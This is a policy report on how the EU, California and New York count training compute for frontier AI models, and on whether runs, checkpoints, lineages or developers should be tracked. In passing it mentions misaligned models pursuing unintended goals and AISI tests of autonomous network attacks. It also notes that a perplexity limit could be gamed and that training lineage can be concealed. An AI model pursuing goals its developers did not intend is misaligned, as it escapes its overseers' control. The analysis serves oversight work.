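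President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first such threshold, at 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuned versions of the models it covered, but the governor vetoed the bill. No federal law had replaced the executive order by March 2026, when the law firm Cooley reviewed the state rules in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The White House was then urging Congress to override state AI laws.

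### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in total is presumed to belong to this class. A provider can contest this by showing that its model lacks the abilities of the most advanced models, but not by citing the model's safeguards. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class because of its capabilities or impact.

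The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward the total. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. Everything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, counts as part of the same model, so mid-training, long-context extension and RL don't create new ones.

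A provider must estimate the total before pretraining starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists, because later training could push the total past it. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. The table summarises what the provider has to include.

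| Counts toward the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| All training that updates the model's weights | Testing the model, including attempts to get around its safeguards |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data the developer then discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training every model whose weights went into a merger, or whose weights the new model started from | Training a teacher model used in distillation |
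| | Training reward models and similar helpers |
| | Research that only teaches the staff something, such as failed data experiments |

Providers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, so the attempts a model makes during RL presumably count too, including the groups of failed attempts that the K2 Team discarded.

Two ways of combining expert models therefore give different totals. The K2 Team merged its five experts' weights, so all five rounds of RL would count. Reflection distilled its two experts into Beam, so their RL would not have to count.

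The small reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 show the same gap. A small model's total would include the original Qwen or Llama training, because the model started from those weights, but not R1's own RL. The total would include only the computation R1 used to write the training examples, and only if those examples were not public.

#### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it changes the model significantly. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original carried systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines say that few modifications may currently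 be large enough.

The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. If it were a fixed number of operations, the same fine-tuning job would count as minor for a small model and major for a large one.

Under this test, who does the training matters a great deal. The original team ran the extended RL for Olmo 3, so that work would add to Olmo 3's total. The extended RL took about an eighth of the GPU time of pretraining. If another company had run it, the work would probably have fallen well below one third, and that company would not have become the provider of the improved model.

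If a modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The Act defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU figure. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition has no list like the EU's, so it doesn't settle whether the computation used to write synthetic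 data counts.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started to train such a model, if it has used or intends to use that much computing power. It must publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

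SB 53 uses a compute threshold to determine which models it covers, but it lets these large developers decide when a change to a covered model is substantial enough to require a new report. Their frameworks have to explain how they decide. A long RL run on an old model might therefore require a new report at one company and not at another.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), set the same threshold and use the same wording to count later fine-tuning and RL. The original version, signed in December 2025, also covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation", which it defined as using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), this applied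 if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

That clause would have brought some student models under the law because of their teacher models. In March 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the original article and replaced it with one based largely on California's law. The new version doesn't mention distillation, so a student model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations.

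California will review its threshold every year. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that coverage.

### One model under all three laws

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The model then goes through two modifications of 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations each, which could be one round of RL for programming and one for office work. A different company distils the finished model into a smaller student, which starts from random weights. Training the student takes 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and generating its training text with the teacher takes another 0.3 × 10²⁵. The company discards some of that text.

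| Case | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Covered: 3 × 10²⁵ is above the systemic-risk threshold | Not covered: less than a third of 10²⁶ |
| The original developer makes both modifications | Added together: still one covered model, now at 4.2 × 10²⁵ | Added together, but 4.2 × 10²⁵ is still not covered |
| Another company makes both modifications | 20% of the original each, 40% together; unclear whether they add up | Not covered |
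| Two other companies make one modification each | Neither company reaches one third | Not covered |
| Student, if its training text is private | Covered: 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Not covered |
| Student, if its training text is public | Below the threshold: 0.8 × 10²⁵ | Not covered |

The third row is the hardest case because the one-third test refers to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, and the paragraphs that set out the test don't cover a company that modifies the same model twice. The company becomes a provider only if the two modifications count together. It would then become one during the second, when its total compute passes 10²⁵ operations, a third of the original's 3 × 10²⁵. A company could also split one long RL run into two shorter ones, which might produce much the same model.

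If a company couldn't find out or estimate the base model's compute, its threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁵. The first modification, at 6 × 10²⁴, would then be enough to make it the provider. In this example, a base-model developer that kept its compute figure secret could make another company responsible for a modification that would otherwise have been too small to count.

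The student's true total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations is just above the EU threshold, but an honest estimate of 0.9 × 10²⁵ would fall below it and still be within the permitted 30% margin of error. None of these laws counts the teacher's own 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations toward the student's total.

The American rules set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the base model would need twelve more rounds of RL, at 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations each, to pass it. If the base model had instead taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations, its developer's first round of RL would bring the total to 9.6 × 10²⁵ and the second to 10.2 × 10²⁵. The second round would make it a frontier model, although the pretraining run was below the threshold.

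The result could change if another company made the same two modifications. Under both state laws, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The original developer would have used only 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the second company 1.2 × 10²⁵, so on a natural reading neither would be a frontier developer, even though the final weights could be identical. This reading is uncertain, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the laws apply to them.

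Under New York's original law, a student distilled from this larger model would have counted as a frontier model if the teacher had cost more than $100 million in compute and the distillation had cost more than $5 million. Under the amended law, the student doesn't count, because its own total is about a tenth of the threshold.

### When companies reassess their models

Company policies are generally based on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. Nine of the companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and nine, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, specify when or how often they will run evaluations. The policies usually call for evaluations during training, before release and after release, so a single test at the end of pretraining would not satisfy a typical policy.

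The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". If a system reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it and security controls during its development. If a system reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the system. A training stage that raised a system to Critical would therefore bring new requirements immediately, however little compute the stage used.

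The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it. It has separate levels for misuse, machine learning research and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Like OpenAI's, these levels are based on what a model can do, not on the number of operations used to train it.

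Anthropic has moved furthest from assessing models one at a time. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, requires Risk Reports on the safety of the company's models at the time of publication. These reports describe what the models can do, how people might misuse them, how the models might cause harm themselves, and what protections the company has. The policy also suggests that industry-wide rules could let developers use one analysis for a broad category of models instead of writing a new one for every release.

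Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary of version 3.0, says that between reports, Anthropic must also publish a discussion of how the risks have changed if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. Whether a new model requires a discussion therefore depends on which models the last report covered.

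One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, depends on the overall pace of progress rather than on any single model. Anthropic would consider it met if that pace doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic would compare the pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.

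### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report included an unreleased model, called "Model 2", that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both models heavily for coding and agentic work, and that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release them.

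The report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. An assessment tied to public releases would have left out Model 2, although Anthropic's staff already relied on it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report contains a lot of new information that Anthropic did not have to reveal.

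State law requires less public information about such a model. In California, a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a frontier model available to others. A large developer must still assess the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally and send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Those summaries are exempt from the public records law. New York's amended law has a similar requirement.

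In the EU, an internal model can count as on the market if the company uses it for processes essential to a product or service it sells. Heavy use for coding might meet that test, but the guidelines don't specify how much reliance makes a model essential. The AI Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

An unreleased model can also affect a public one through training data. If a developer used an unreleased model to write private training text for its next release, the EU guidelines would count the computation used to write the text but not the computation used to train the model that wrote it.

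## If not the single run, what should be tracked?

No single unit covers every way a model can gain a dangerous capability. The main candidates are the training run, with compute summed across all its stages; the individual checkpoint; the developer as a whole; and the model lineage, meaning all checkpoints and models descended from one base model, plus their teacher models. Lineage is the most informative unit when a capability comes from a teacher model, but it is the hardest to define. The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which the law would place duties on large developers, evaluators would test checkpoints after each major change, and summed compute would help to find developers that nobody was watching.

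### The run, with all its compute

In a 2025 article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI accepts that lawmakers had practical reasons to choose total compute, but argues that it is becoming a worse guide to what models can do. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably meant a more capable model. Epoch AI sees three problems with relying on compute now.

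One problem with adding up compute across stages is that the same amount of compute adds more capability in some stages than in others. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The reasoning model o1, which Epoch AI believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o, scored 77% at its high setting, and the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the extra training, because o1 also uses more compute to answer each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 RL updates, which added only about 20% to the compute used in pretraining.

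An obvious repair is to count RL operations more heavily, so that the total becomes C_pre + w · C_RL. But no fixed weight w would be right. Suppose ability is a product, A(C_pre) × B(C_RL), much like the earlier toy example of knowledge and skill. The value of one more RL operation relative to one more pretraining operation is then

w = (A · B′) / (A′ · B),

where A′ and B′ are the rates at which A and B grow with compute. This ratio changes as either stage grows. The same RL adds little to a weak base model and a lot to a strong one. Epoch AI similarly concludes that researchers don't yet understand these interactions well enough to build a better total.

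Compute totals also leave out some of the compute behind a model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Reward models, which score a model's attempts during RL, also take a lot of compute that most rules don't count. Generating synthetic data can take a lot too. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget.

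Epoch AI's remaining criticism is that training compute can't reflect what happens after training. A coding tool such as Claude Code makes the underlying model far more useful by giving it software to work with, but adds nothing to training compute.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives two more reasons why lawmakers found scale a convenient target. Large pretraining runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track. Scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its compute and data, also let regulators roughly estimate what a planned run will produce. Caputo uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the most that developers can achieve by scaling pretraining alone. If progress beyond it comes from other methods, more companies can compete, and regulators can no longer rely on watching the few that can afford the largest runs.

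The EU's compute threshold is formally only a presumption, but Caputo expects it to matter more in practice than the wording suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff and the regulator can't examine every model. Caputo also points out that the Act regulates "models", while much of the risk may now come from agents and systems built around them.

Part of this argument is out of date. Caputo wrote when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs and some researchers expected training text to run out. But the perplexity figures that Cotra and Denain analysed show pretraining improving much faster in 2026 than in the preceding years. Lawmakers still can't predict which stage will drive progress next, and compute summed over all stages would remain a better measure through such changes than pretraining compute alone.

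Summed compute remains useful as a first filter. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing at the highest levels of compute spending, so a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Pretraining is also still the largest visible commitment a developer makes.

The growth of RL may even help a filter based on total training compute, because it raises the total. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, which can't last, RL that started at a tenth of pretraining's compute would overtake it in about five months. The filter fails mainly when a small amount of training has a large effect, or when the ability comes from a teacher model whose training compute the rules don't count.

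### The checkpoint

Claude Mythos Preview shows why a model's name is not a precise enough label for a safety test. The first checkpoint that AISI tested, in April 2026, finished the institute's 32-step network attack, "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", an attack on industrial control systems. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the exercise's ordinary computer network, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking the industrial equipment.

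Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The institute concluded that notable jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases".

Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference well. If three successes fell at random among 20 attempts at Cooling Tower, all three would land on the newer checkpoint about one time in ten. But the newer checkpoint also did better on other tests. On a range of security benchmarks, Epoch AI found the earlier checkpoint very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That puts it roughly four months of normal progress behind the newer one, with a wide margin of error.

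Anthropic's partners had the stronger checkpoint from the start, so the institute's published results described a weaker model than the one already in use for about a month.

Testing checkpoints avoids this confusion, because a good test can detect an ability without anyone knowing whether it came from RL or from a teacher model.

The main weakness of tracking checkpoints is that there are far too many to test. Developers save them constantly and can make a new one in minutes by merging two others. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for an attempt at one of its network exercises, so ten attempts at each of the two exercises could take 2 billion tokens for one checkpoint. Someone has to decide which changes justify a new test, and that again requires ranking training stages by importance.

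A checkpoint's score also depends on how evaluators test it. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest of AISI's shorter security tasks, but not the sixth. With the same weights but no limit, it solved the sixth every time.

Finally, a test comes too late to prevent the training that produced the ability, and it can't show what the next stage will add.

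### The lineage

Two models can behave alike but differ in what an attacker could bring out of them. Lee and colleagues' two student models showed this difference when they were retrained on Korean. Although ordinary tests of the finished checkpoints would have missed it, a record of where each model's weights came from would have revealed it.

Lineage records would also let developers apply a finding about one model to related models. Suppose a developer discovers that its filter missed a collection of virology papers. Every model that started from the affected base model may contain knowledge from those papers, even after unlearning, and every student trained on those models' answers may have picked up some of it. With a record of each model's parents and teachers, the developer would know which models to test again.

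It is hard to decide where a lineage stops. Olmo 3 trained on text generated by models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and some of those models were themselves trained on other models' output. Ordinary web pages now also contain text from many language models, so a strict definition would put nearly all recent models in one lineage.

A rule that simply added the teacher's compute to the student's would give a small model fine-tuned on a thousand of the teacher's answers almost the same total as one trained on billions of tokens of them. The total should reflect how much ability passed from teacher to student, but there is no accepted way to measure that. A practical rule might cover only a new model's direct parents, meaning the model whose weights it started from and any model that generated a large share of its training data or graded its attempts. Whoever wrote the rule would still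 have to decide what counts as a large share.

One model can also influence another without passing on any weights or text. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a powerful model that discovers a better network design, which its developer then uses to train a new model with much less compute. They ask whether the new model should inherit the old one's legal status, what should happen if people contributed to the discovery, and whether the status should pass on again if the new model finds another improvement.

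The more immediate problem may be that some developers conceal their models' parents. If Anthropic's accusations are correct, several companies trained models on Claude's outputs without permission, and they would be very unlikely to list Claude as a parent.

### The developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. Covered companies might have to disclose their riskiest activities, appoint a chief risk officer or hire outside auditors. At the strict end, they might face continuous inspection, as nuclear plants do. The paper takes no position on these duties, because its argument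 is about whom the law should cover.

Much of their case rests on questions that a model-level rule must settle but a company-level rule can avoid. If a run fails and restarts from an older checkpoint, should the lost work count? If a model keeps learning after release, is all of its use part of training? How much can a developer change a model before it becomes a new one? Under a company-level rule, the developer would periodically report major new capabilities in any model it is training, storing or using. It would also report any decision likely to bring a large jump in capabilities, whether it called the change a new model, an update or a new training method. Such a rule would have covered both checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

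Some dangers also arise from combining a company's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some. Each may pose little danger alone, but the agent could get the facts from the weaker one. Other risks, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee, have little to do with any particular model's properties.

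They also warn against using dangerous capabilities themselves as the legal trigger. If finding such a capability brought a developer under the law, the developer would have a reason not to look for it. A trigger based on spending covers the developer regardless of test results.

One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. Their reply seems right for the largest developers.

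The more serious objection is that smaller companies may also produce dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if risky capabilities spread widely, rules for the biggest companies might not be enough. They argue that such rules would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, but concede that they have no very good answer for less advanced systems. This gap matters because a company can download a capable open-weight model, or buy access to a closed one, and use distillation to improve its own model for far less than $1 billion.

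A mixed design could reduce the problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a law under which training one very large model would bring all of a company's risky activities under regulation. California's and New York's laws already do something similar, although the duties they impose mostly concern frontier models.

### What Anthropic's delay achieved

Anthropic's decision at the end of November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model is a test of what a developer achieves by holding back a single stage. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety projects. Its existing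 models remained available.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The figure is so small mainly because research and development continue in the meantime. Staff can keep applying RL to existing models, building new training tasks and testing pretraining methods on a small scale. When the large run begins, it can use whatever they have learned. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes this progress, which developers have made but not yet used, as an overhang.

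That analysis concerns an idea from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that developers agree not to pretrain models beyond a certain level of perplexity. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but consider it incomplete. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that can fully automate AI research. They add that developers could game a limit on one stage. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is.

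The table compares the delay with three other measures that the AI Futures Project has modelled. The cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The "intelligence explosion" is very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI.

| Measure | How long it applies | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by six weeks | Once | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
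| Wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research | Throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| Wait 60–90 days before using a new model for AI research | Every model improvement from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |
| Limit research on capabilities to 15% of a developer's compute | Continuously from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion arrives about a year later |

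The rows are not directly comparable, because the pretraining delay happens once while the other measures keep applying, and the milestones differ. All four estimates also depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development. Still, it is plausible that the cap has by far the largest estimated effect, because it is the only one of the four measures that limits a developer's work on capabilities as a whole.

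Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Holding back one model therefore has much the same weakness as holding back one stage.

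Anthropic's delay could still be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues for slowing down enough to handle the risks, not for stopping. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of the next model's weights, a benefit the two-to-three-day figure doesn't measure. Moving 100 staff might also slow capabilities research more than the delay itself does.

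Outsiders can't easily judge how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and compute on post-training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders couldn't tell from a record of training runs. Larsen and Dean's proposal would come closer to settling the question. Developers would regularly disclose how they divide all their compute among customers, safety work and capabilities research, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

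### Three ways to gain a capability

The table rates each unit on three cases: knowledge gained in pretraining, skill gained through RL, and an ability gained from a teacher.

| Unit | Knowledge from pretraining | Skill from RL | Ability from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, with summed compute | Good: the run is large and known in advance | Weak: a small rise in compute can bring a large gain | Poor: the total omits the teacher's training |
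| Checkpoint | Fair: tests can find the knowledge but not what later skill will add | Good, if evaluators test again after RL | Good at finding the ability, but not its source |
| Lineage | Good: a finding about the base model applies to its descendants | Fair: records that RL happened, not what it achieved | Good if the developer names the teacher, poor if it hides it |
| Developer | Good for large companies, poor once others can download the weights | Good, even for unreleased models | Good if one large company owns both models, poor if a small company trains the student |

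A rule about training runs suits knowledge best, because the developer chooses the corpus before training begins, and filtering can keep a subject out of the weights only at that point. A regulator can learn from a compute estimate that a large run is coming, but would have to ask separately about the data.

The main options for tracking capabilities gained through RL are checkpoints and developers, and the two work well together. A duty on the developer ensures that someone reports a new round of RL on an old or unreleased model. Testing the resulting checkpoint then shows whether that round changed the model's capabilities.

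The teacher case is the hardest, and the best place to intervene may be the company that owns the teacher. It can watch for customers who collect outputs on a large scale, as Anthropic says it has done. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil from. A rule that held back only public releases would have some of this effect too, because outsiders can't query a model that stays inside the company. But the developer could still use that model to teach its own next release.

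Even tracking all four units together would leave a gap. A small company could take an open-weight model, train it on a rival's outputs without saying so, and publish the result. The company's spending and compute could stay below the thresholds, and the model's record of its parent models would be false. A test of the published checkpoint could still reveal the danger, but under these rules nobody would have to run one, and by then anyone could have downloaded the weights.
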